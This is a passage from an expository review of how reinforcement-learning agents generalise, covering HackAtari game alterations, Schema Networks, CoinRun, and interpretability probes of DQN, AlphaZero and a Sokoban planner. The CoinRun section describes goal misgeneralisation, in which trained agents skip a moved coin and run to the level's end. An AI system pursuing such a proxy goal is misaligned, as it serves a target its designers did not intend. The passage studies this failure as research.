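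Buckner's position is therefore compatible with theirs. A convolutional network can abstract in his sense, by giving many images of a paddle the same description, without having a concept of a paddle that would be useful in another game.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

We can't tell from reward alone what an agent has learned. For example, in a simplified version of Pong, the ball might arrive at one of five heights, and the agent might earn a point by moving its paddle to the same height. If the opponent follows the ball perfectly, its paddle is level with the ball in every training screen.

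Moving to the height of the ball and moving to the height of the opponent's paddle now work equally well. The two rules choose the same action on every training screen, so they earn the same reward and produce the same values. Q-learning therefore makes the same corrections whichever rule the network is closer to, and more practice on the same screens doesn't help. The opponent's paddle has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right.

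Suppose that someone freezes the opponent's paddle at the middle height, while the ball still arrives at all five heights equally often.

| Rule | Correct in training | Correct with the paddle frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the ball's height | 5 in 5 | 5 in 5 |
| Go to the opponent's height | 5 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

The second rule now succeeds only when the ball arrives in the middle. This limitation was not visible in the agent's old score. Training contained only five of the 25 possible combinations of ball height and paddle height, so it did not determine what the agent would do in the other 20.

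None of the theories above solves this problem. Occam's razor doesn't help choose between the rules, since they are equally simple. Chollet gives a related example in which the simplest rule for some labelled points on a line fails on a new point, while a program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Copying from stored screens may fail here too. Suppose the paddle is frozen in the middle with the ball at the top, and the stored screens include one with both in the middle and another with both at the top. If the paddle covers more pixels than the ball, the screen with both in the middle is the closer match, and copying it sends the agent to the wrong place. Richens's theorem doesn't solve the problem either, because it concerns competence in the original environment. A world model can predict every training screen correctly without representing that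 the paddle follows the ball and not the reverse.

Which rule a network learns must therefore depend on something other than reward, such as its architecture, its random starting weights, or a paddle being larger and easier to detect than a ball. An imperfect opponent would help a little. If its paddle were out of line on one screen in a hundred, the wrong rule would lose at most 1% of the available points, which is a weak training signal. Real Pong is more complicated because the ball moves and the opponent sometimes misses, so experiments are needed to find out how much a trained agent relies on the opponent's paddle.

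## What happens when a game is changed after training

An agent that follows the opponent's paddle and an agent that follows the ball can earn the same score in Pong. Researchers tell such agents apart by training them on one version of a game and testing them on an altered version without further training, a method called zero-shot testing. If an agent relied on something that the alteration removed, its score should fall.

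A score can also fall because the altered game is harder. With faster enemies, even a player who understood the original game perfectly would lose points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that make games easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and one change stops all the cars. A player who had been dodging the cars should now cross more often. If an agent crosses less often, extra difficulty is not a good explanation.

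"Easier" here means easier for people. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people score at least as well after it, which they checked in a study with human players.

### Editing the memory of a running game

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues could not rewrite the rules directly. Their software, HackAtari, changes the contents of the console's working memory while a game runs. That memory holds information such as each object's position and speed.

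In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. To break this link, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is travelling towards the agent. Whenever the value is positive, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball. The agent's task is unchanged.

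HackAtari contains more than 224 such variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested 32 of them, in 17 games, on six kinds of pixel-trained agent. Four were DQN and its descendants C51, MDQN and i-DQN. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn a policy directly instead of deriving it from the values of actions. Other researchers had published most of the agents, and all had trained only on the original games, usually for 200 million frames.

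A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides. Random play scores about −21. DQN scored 19 in the original game and −15 against the opponent that stands still. PPO fell from 18 to −15, and the other three DQN-type agents also lost heavily. Only IMPALA still outscored its opponent, with a score of 9 before the change and 6 after.

Two changes to Breakout count against the idea that any unfamiliar image would have confused these networks, whether or not they used the opponent's paddle. When HackAtari coloured every brick red, DQN's score rose from 123 to 144 and PPO's from 391 to 413. When it coloured the paddle and the ball red instead, both scores fell to 4. The bricks cover far more of the screen, so the size of the loss must depend on what changed and not only on how much of the image changed.

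Blüml and colleagues add that a common way of inspecting networks would not have revealed the problem in Pong. Maps of which pixels most affect PPO's choices highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to attend to everything that matters. But the maps don't show how the network uses each object.

### Agents and people on 15 games

For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited players online and assigned each one a single game. Everyone practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the software recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The article gives the number of players as 128 in one place and, without explanation, 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for reasons such as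 stopping play or reporting technical problems.

To compare games with different scoring, they measured each player's change relative to random play:

```
change = [ (altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original) ]
         / | original − random on original |
```

In Pong, DQN scored 19 in the original game and −15 in the altered one, which are 39.6 and 5.6 points above random play. Its margin over random play therefore fell by 86%. People averaged −15.2 in the original and −12.2 in the altered game, so their margin rose by 55%.

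By this measure, people clearly improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their performance fell slightly in Bank Heist and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation uses a different maze. IMPALA, which did best after the changes among the pixel-trained agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse. The table gives the raw scores for seven games.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
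|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
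| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The percentages and the raw scores give different impressions. DQN lost 91% of its advantage over random play in Space Invaders and still outscored the people, who were beginners. In Pong, its score fell to roughly the level at which people started. The results therefore show how much of a skill survives a change, not that people play the altered games better in general. The percentages can also mislead. One of IMPALA's ten large losses is in Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss because random play scores about 90 in the altered version.

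Averaged over all 17 games, IMPALA's score on the variations stayed above that of professional human testers on the original games, so agents trained on pixels don't always fail when a game is changed. But IMPALA scored zero on the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA did relatively well because of its training method. Its network is also more elaborate than the standard one, which could explain the result too. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they write in one place that PPO used the standard network and in another that it used a network of IMPALA's type.

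The comparison also favours people in several ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. They had already practised for about half an hour and had years of experience with roads, balls and mazes. The sample instruction page for Freeway told players that all the cars had stopped. The human averages are also uncertain because the groups were small, with a minimum of eight people per game. In Amidar, people averaged 360 points on the altered version, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 to 930.

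People's background and 15 minutes of learning don't explain why the agents got worse at easier games. But an agent with the same background and learning time might also have adapted, so the fact that people adapted and the agents didn't is weaker evidence of a specific difference in how they reason.

### A shortcut or a missing skill

Blüml and colleagues conclude that their agents consistently learn shortcuts. The evidence for this is good in Pong, because the agent needs the same skill and earns points in the same way in both versions, and the change mainly removes a cue.

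In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, and she earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, every agent trained on pixels scored below 100, compared with 6,000 to 14,000 in the original game. Blüml and colleagues see a conflict with human goals because the agents put fighting before the rescue, but the game rewarded fighting with points. An agent that had learned to earn its points from monkeys could read every cue correctly and still do badly without them, because its skill was narrow and it had never needed to become good at climbing to the joey.

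Freeway lies in between. The route to a point is unchanged, so an agent that stops crossing has not learned "cross when the way is clear". HackAtari also has a second version with stationary cars, in which they stop at the edge. MDQN scored 0.4 in the first version and 40 in the second, which is better than its 34 in moving traffic. IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. Each agent's policy apparently happened to work for one arrangement of stationary cars and not for the other.

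Defenders of these agents can fairly attribute the failures to training on only one version of each game, which never required the agents to generalise. Nothing in ordinary Pong rewards an agent for ignoring the opponent's paddle. But Blüml and colleagues are answering a stronger claim from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, that agents in difficult environments must use their representations to "generalize past experience to new situations". The trained DQN networks mostly failed to generalise in this way.

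Blüml and colleagues also take their results as evidence against the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues that reward is enough. They argue that an agent won't learn to understand a game from reward unless its designers also build in suitable biases and test it properly. The results damage the hypothesis less than this suggests, because an agent has little need to track the ball itself when its opponent always shadows the ball. The obvious next steps are to give the agent a different representation of the game or to train it in a more varied game.

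### Rules that mention objects instead of screens

Eight years before HackAtari, a Californian company named Vicarious tried the first of these. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained programs on Breakout and tested them on altered versions. (This is Tom Silver, not DeepMind's David Silver.)

A Schema Network doesn't receive an image. It receives a list of entities, each with a position and attributes such as "part of the ball" or "part of a brick". From experience it learns small rules, or schemas, about what happens next. A schema has a set of conditions on an entity and its near neighbours, sometimes including the player's action, and it predicts one attribute or a reward when all the conditions hold:

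```
schema       =  condition 1 AND condition 2 AND ...
prediction   =  schema 1 OR schema 2 OR ... OR (nothing moves it, so it stays put)
```

One schema might be "if the ball is moving down and part of the paddle is directly below it, the ball moves up next". The program adds schemas one at a time. Each new schema must predict events that the existing ones missed, without predicting anything that did not happen in the recorded data. Schemas with few conditions are preferred.

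To choose an action, the program runs its schemas forward to find rewards that might be reachable, picks the soonest one, and works backwards to find actions that lead to it. It has no stored policy that a new layout could make obsolete. If the paddle sits higher on the screen, a rule about a ball next to a paddle still applies, because it doesn't depend on the paddle's height.

Kansky and colleagues compared this program with A3C, a leading model-free method of the time. They trained one version of A3C on images alone and another on images with added channels that marked the shapes and the parts of the paddle. These are the average zero-shot scores:

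| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In another test, a brick's colour determined whether it was worth +1 or −1. The colours were mixed at random during training, but in the test all the +1 bricks were on one side and all the −1 bricks were on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the +1 side and averaged 5.8. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8 when given images and 1.6 when given entities.

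The comparison has gaps. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what most HackAtari agents received, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard game, so the change in its score can't be calculated. Its score of 0.6 also has a standard deviation of 20. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) gives scores before and after a change to a home-made version of Space Invaders. A3C averaged 44.2 in the original and 34.5 when the shields were 3% higher, while the Schema Network averaged 46.5 and 45.4. A small shift in the shields had therefore already hurt A3C in this version before one hurt DQN in HackAtari.

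The more important limitation is that Vicarious supplied the entities. A separate vision system would have to find them in the image, which Vicarious argued isn't hard for Atari games. Its versions of Breakout were also deterministic, with no uncertainty about what was where. So the result shows that rules about objects transfer well once a program has the objects, which is a large part of what structural abstraction requires. It doesn't show whether a program could learn such rules from pixels by itself. Giving A3C similar information helped with the raised paddle and the juggling but not with the other two layouts, so the form of the Schema Network's rules and its ability to plan must also contribute to its advantage.

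An agent can have a predictive model and still cope poorly when a game changes. *Before We Adapt* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found weak zero-shot generalisation in Dreamer, a well-known agent that learns a world model from images. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) took world models from successful Atari agents, froze them, and trained new policies inside them. The new policies scored lower than the original ones in 23 of 26 games for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for an agent named STORM. When the frozen models generated long stretches of Pong, the ball or the paddle sometimes vanished, or the ball reversed direction for no reason. These results come from one training run per agent, but they suggest that a model can be good enough to train a strong player without containing a reliable rule that balls persist and rebound.

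### More levels, and a coin in the wrong place

The other remedy is variety in training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that makes this easy to study because a program generates its levels. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. The only reward is for the coin. Researchers can train an agent on a chosen number of levels, test it on new ones, and see how the gap between the two scores shrinks as the number of training levels grows.

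An agent trained on only a few levels can succeed by memorising each one. The 2018 paper reports that, with enough levels and training, its algorithms learn a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, including new ones. This is good evidence against the claim that agents trained on pixels can only repeat what they have practised. Procgen, a later collection of games that includes CoinRun, generates its levels in the same way.

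CoinRun's levels differ only in what the level generator varies, and it always puts the coin at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" therefore earn the same reward on every level, so adding more levels of the same kind can't teach an agent to prefer one over the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated them by moving the coin. Its agents trained with the coin at the end and then played levels with the coin in a random accessible place. They often missed the coin and carried on to the end. The title gives this kind of failure its name, goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. It differs from the collapse in Pong, where the agent stops playing well. These agents still ran, jumped and avoided obstacles, and went to the wrong place. (Whether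 it is right to say that such an agent has a goal needs a different sort of test.)

Counting coins understates the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how many coins a player picks up in passing, got 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the agent did run straight past coins. The 2021 paper used a similar check, an invisible coin, and found that its agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

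In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less common as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that limited variation in the coin's position was enough. After training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, an agent went for coins throughout the level.

Varied training also works outside simple games. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained a single policy on many drone-racing tracks, and the policy flew new tracks without further training, in simulation and with real drones. A second version did so from camera images.

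So pixel-trained agents can generalise well when the relevant features vary during training, but someone has to know which features to vary. Randomising the coin's position is easy once someone suspects that it matters, but training on 100,000 levels had not revealed the problem, because the agent's score stayed high throughout. The 2023 paper tried to reduce this dependence on foresight by letting an agent keep learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved. It presents the result as a success, but the agent had experience of the changed game, so this was not a zero-shot test.

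### Agents that receive objects

Rules about objects transferred well in Breakout, so ordinary agents might also fail less when a game changes if they received objects instead of raw images. Blüml and colleagues tested this with several kinds of agent, all trained with PPO. Some receive images with object masks, which blank out the background and leave only the objects. Others receive binary masks, which also remove colour and reduce the image to a pattern of on and off. Other agents receive a list of objects with their types and positions. SCoBots choose actions from such symbolic descriptions, in some cases with a decision tree that a person can read.

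| Change | PPO on pixels | PPO on object masks | PPO on binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid, different colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing, players swap sides | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
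| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |

The masks largely solved the problem of colour, as expected for binary masks, which contain no colour. In Pong, they also prevented most of the drop in performance, even though the opponent's paddle was still visible, the shortcut was still available and the reward was the same. The change in input evidently affected which of the two rules the network came closer to learning, although the experiment doesn't show why.

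The masks did not help in Freeway or Kangaroo, and in Boxing they hurt performance. After the two boxers swapped places, the pixel-trained agent still won comfortably, while both masked agents lost badly. A mask shows where the objects are, but the network can still learn a rule tied to particular positions, such as "the opponent is on the right", which fails when the positions change. Schema Networks, by contrast, had both objects and rules that applied to them in any position.

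Symbolic agents did better overall. The SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, and SCoBots had the smallest average loss across all the variations, at 20%. One of the object-based agents crossed the road 41 times when the cars were stopped, up from 30. But all the object-based agents performed much worse on most of the changes to gameplay. The comparison with pixel-based agents isn't entirely even, because some of the mask agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, and their scores on the original River Raid were about half as high.

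*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for describing objects in relative instead of absolute terms to address this kind of weakness, and it uses HackAtari's variations to test agents trained on 13 of the original games. *JAXtari* (2026) presents a faster version of the Arcade Learning Environment in which each game comes with ready-made modifications, from new colours to new rules, partly so that researchers can routinely look for shortcuts. Such tests may become less informative as they become standard. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could overfit to HackAtari's own variations, the same risk that led Togelius and his colleagues to keep the games in their competition secret.

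## What researchers find inside trained networks

Changing a game can expose an agent's weakness without revealing the cause, which may be easier to find in the network itself. Each unit in a network produces a number, called its activation, in response to an input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record or change these numbers while the agent plays. But the numbers have no labels, and a single layer may produce thousands of them, so researchers use saliency maps, probes and interventions to work out what they represent.

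### Saliency maps, probes and interventions

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence the network's output. One way to make a map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much its output changes, and repeat across the whole image. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) notes that one such method needs hundreds of runs to map a single frame.

The map shows that a patch matters, but not what the network uses it for. A Pong agent might, for example, wait until the ball approaches and then move to the height of the opponent's paddle. Hiding the ball would keep the agent still, so the map would highlight the ball even though the agent never uses the ball's height. This could be why the maps that Blüml and colleagues inspected highlighted the ball in an agent that failed once its opponent stood still. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*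 (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) cites a more basic problem. In an earlier study, such explanations looked the same for a trained network as for an untrained one.

A probe is a small separate model that tries to predict some fact about the game from the activations. It is usually linear:

```
prediction  =  w₁ × z₁  +  w₂ × z₂  +  ...  +  b
```

Here the z's are activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples before testing the probe on new ones. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. They also train a second probe on the raw input, and if the first does much better, the network has put the information into a form that is easier to read. Even so, the network may not use that information to choose its actions.

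Researchers can test whether an agent uses an internal representation by changing it and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Almost any large change will disrupt a network, so they need a control, such as a random change of the same size. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit can push a network far from any state it reaches in normal play, and the later layers may then produce nonsense.

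### Objects in a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied several of these methods to an agent that plays CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels. They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed fewer than 1% of levels. It received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory. It was rewarded only for getting the coin, so its value function estimated the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

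Hilton and colleagues used attribution, a method related to the saliency map, to divide the value estimate among the activations in a hidden layer. By grouping activations that contributed in similar ways, they found features that respond to coins, to buzzsaws (fixed obstacles that kill on contact) and to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

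These features also explained some mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect play.

Hilton and colleagues then edited the weights of the next layer to make it ignore one feature at a time, and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each network failed because of each hazard.

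| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws but left its other skills intact, so the network used the feature to avoid buzzsaws, though it also had other means of doing so. When Hilton and colleagues instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the feature increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did.

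A network trained on CoinRun has a common representation for enemies moving left, although the game draws its enemies in several ways. This is good evidence of visual abstraction, but the abstraction may be shallow. Hilton and colleagues think the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels, which works because CoinRun contains only a handful of visual patterns.

Researchers found more interpretable features in agents trained on a wider variety of game levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers who graded the networks' features judged 20% of them interpretable on average. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The grading was subjective,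 and the graders could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks form interpretable features when training varies enough at the relevant level of abstraction, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

The evidence does not show structural abstraction. Features for rules or for relations between objects might be expected in the later layers, but the features there seemed to be mixtures that Hilton and colleagues could not decipher. A coin feature that raises the value estimate also does not show that the agent is pursuing the coin. Other CoinRun agents ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Hilton and colleagues point out that the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, so a network could divide the credit between them in many ways. It might raise its estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for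 the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with the same total.

### A DQN compared with the brain

Another way to interpret a network is to compare it with a brain doing the same task. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) used functional MRI to scan six people while they played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders for 90 minutes per game. Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers then fed the frames these people had seen to DQNs that had learned the games separately. For each small volume of brain, they fitted a linear model that predicted its activity from the DQN's activations. This method is much like probing, except that the model predicts a brain signal.

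The DQN's activations predicted activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which handles location and movement, and in the posterior parietal cortex, where that pathway leads. They also predicted whether a player was moving left or right, with 84% accuracy in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. In all but one participant, the DQN predicted brain activity better than several alternatives, including a linear summary of the pixels, a network that had learned to compress the images without any reward, and a DQN trained on one of the other games.

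For Pong, Cross and colleagues hand-labelled the position and velocity of the ball and the positions of both paddles. For each pair of moments, they measured how much these labels differed and how much the DQN's activations differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was only 0.06 for the raw pixels, but 0.53 and 0.55 for the DQN's third and fourth layers. Those layers organise the images largely by where the objects are, as one would expect from a network with a visual abstraction of the game.

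Enduro offered a different test because its colours change with the weather and the time of day, and these changes have no bearing on how to drive. Regions late in the visual pathway matched the DQN's weather-insensitive filters more closely than early visual regions did. One of the less useful filters in the same layer detected the score display, and it was among the worst at predicting brain activity in five of the six people. The score changes when the player earns a reward but doesn't cause the reward, so detecting it need not help anyone drive.

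Such a match doesn't show that the DQN and the brain process the game in the same way. Both receive the same images and have to follow the same objects, so they would share much of the same information even if they used it differently. The DQN trained on another game also predicted brain activity better than the linear summary of the pixels, which suggests that part of the match comes from visual processing common to many tasks. In Pong and Enduro, Cross and colleagues also found no clear correspondence between the order of the DQN's layers and the order of brain regions.

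In Pong, both paddles are among the hand-labelled features, so an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle could match the brain data equally well. To connect the brain result with the agents' failure when the opponent stood still, researchers would have to test the same DQNs in that altered game or edit the features that matched the brain data.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

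McGrath and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts such as king safety, which depends on how pieces relate to each other. Two positions can be similar in king safety but look very different. AlphaZero receives the board as a grid of pieces rather than as an image, so the results are not evidence about visual abstraction.

They took some of their concepts from the formulas that an older chess program, Stockfish 8, uses to evaluate a position, and wrote 116 more themselves. Most probes trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and were tested on others. For concepts with a numerical value, McGrath and colleagues measured success as follows:

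```
r²  =  1  −  (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)
```

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. Suppose king safety is 1, 2 and 3 in three positions, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

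Early in AlphaZero's training, probes of its network predicted the chess engine Stockfish's overall score very poorly. After 64,000 of a million training steps, probes of the tenth of the network's 20 blocks of layers, or of a later block, predicted the score with an r² above 0.75. Probes also predicted with increasing accuracy in later blocks whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, although AlphaZero also has a separate search of future moves. The probes predicted other concepts, many of them about pawns, poorly or not at all.

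When the probe was used to predict Stockfish's score, its 12 worst errors in White's favour all came from positions where White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end, but it is more important for AlphaZero's network to account for it. The probe was therefore measuring something related to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues warn that this can happen with any concept, and that their probes measure correlation, not cause. Intervening on one chess concept is also difficult because doing so can change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

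Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people might not have. They represented each candidate as a vector, a weighted combination of activations, and kept it only if another AI agent could learn it and it contained information absent from human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied puzzles that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's solutions. All four were better at solving such puzzles afterward.

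If the grandmasters learned what the vectors represent, AlphaZero had concepts that even the strongest players lacked and that a person could reuse across positions, which would be structural abstraction within chess. But the human study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary. Scores can also improve because players get used to a type of puzzle or to AlphaZero's style, without learning the intended concept.

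The findings above do not show how far the concepts carry beyond ordinary chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), using Chess960, a variant that keeps the rules but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. They studied a different network, a transformer that plays by predicting good moves without any search. It reaches an Elo rating of 2,750 in ordinary chess, which is grandmaster strength, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960.

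Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts on positions from ordinary chess and tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. The best type of probe recognised knight outposts (secure squares for a knight in enemy territory) 84% of the time in ordinary chess and 72% in Chess960. They report an overall drop of 10–20%, although their table shows drops of between about 1 and 12 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

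The probe results are weak evidence that the network's skill depends on familiar positions. A probe may itself learn cues specific to ordinary positions, and it would then fail in Chess960 even if the network represented the concept equally well in both games. The collapse in playing strength is stronger evidence. The probes could still find much of the information in Chess960, even though the network played it badly, so finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network can play well.

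### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further than the chess studies by predicting how an edit would change an agent's behaviour over a whole game. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid with walls. Players have to think ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so a bad push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

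The agent is model-free, but its network could still learn to predict consequences internally. The world-model theorem doesn't settle whether it does, because the agent, like DQN, has only one goal. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses these evaluations to guide its actions.

The agent receives a symbolic description of each square, not pixels. Its network has three layers with memory. Each layer is laid out as an 8 by 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 activations for each square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move.

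For each square, Bush and colleagues probed the network for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe read only the 32 activations for its own square, but it did far better than a probe that read the raw description of the same square. Letting the probes also read neighbouring squares hardly improved the result, so the network stores these predictions square by square.

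Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first moves of a game. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some examples, the network first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate, which suggests that the extra computation improved the plan.

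A network could produce such a plan as a by-product and choose its moves in some other way. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Normally the agent takes the short one. They edited its activations in two places:

1. On squares along the short route, they added the vector that the probe associates with "never". They repeated this at every step.
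2. On one square at the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They stopped once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

They did not mark the rest of the long route, so the network had to find it on its own. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, along with the rates for random vectors of similar size.

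| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random vectors also diverted the agent in many levels, and their success varied widely between vectors, so the relevant measure is how much more often the probe vectors succeeded. For the agent's own route, the gap is around 60 to 70 points in every layer. For a box's route, it is only 25 points in the first layer but 77 in the third. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edited network also formed a new plan along the long route. These results are hard to explain if the plan is a by-product.

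The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which the agent replaced a poor route with a better one. Some further support comes from copies of the network that Bush and colleagues saved after every million of the first 50 million training steps. The copies whose plans could be decoded well with probes also tended to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

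The Sokoban agent comes closer to structural abstraction than the CoinRun agent. Its internal description relates boxes, routes and targets, and the network combines them to suit a new layout. It also formed plans in levels unlike any in its training, with additional boxes or with walls that appeared during play. But the representation consists of facts such as "a box will leave this square to the left", which have no obvious use in Breakout. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but these networks also learned to plan in the game they trained on. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Nobody in these experiments tested whether a trained Sokoban network could reuse its way of planning in a puzzle with the same pushing rules and a different appearance.

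## How people and trained agents learn the same games

Someone who has solved one block-pushing puzzle can use what they learned to solve the next. This reuse of knowledge may explain why people learn games faster than pixel-trained agents, the most obvious difference between the two. By 2017 the best agents outscored people in most Atari games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

### Fifteen minutes of play

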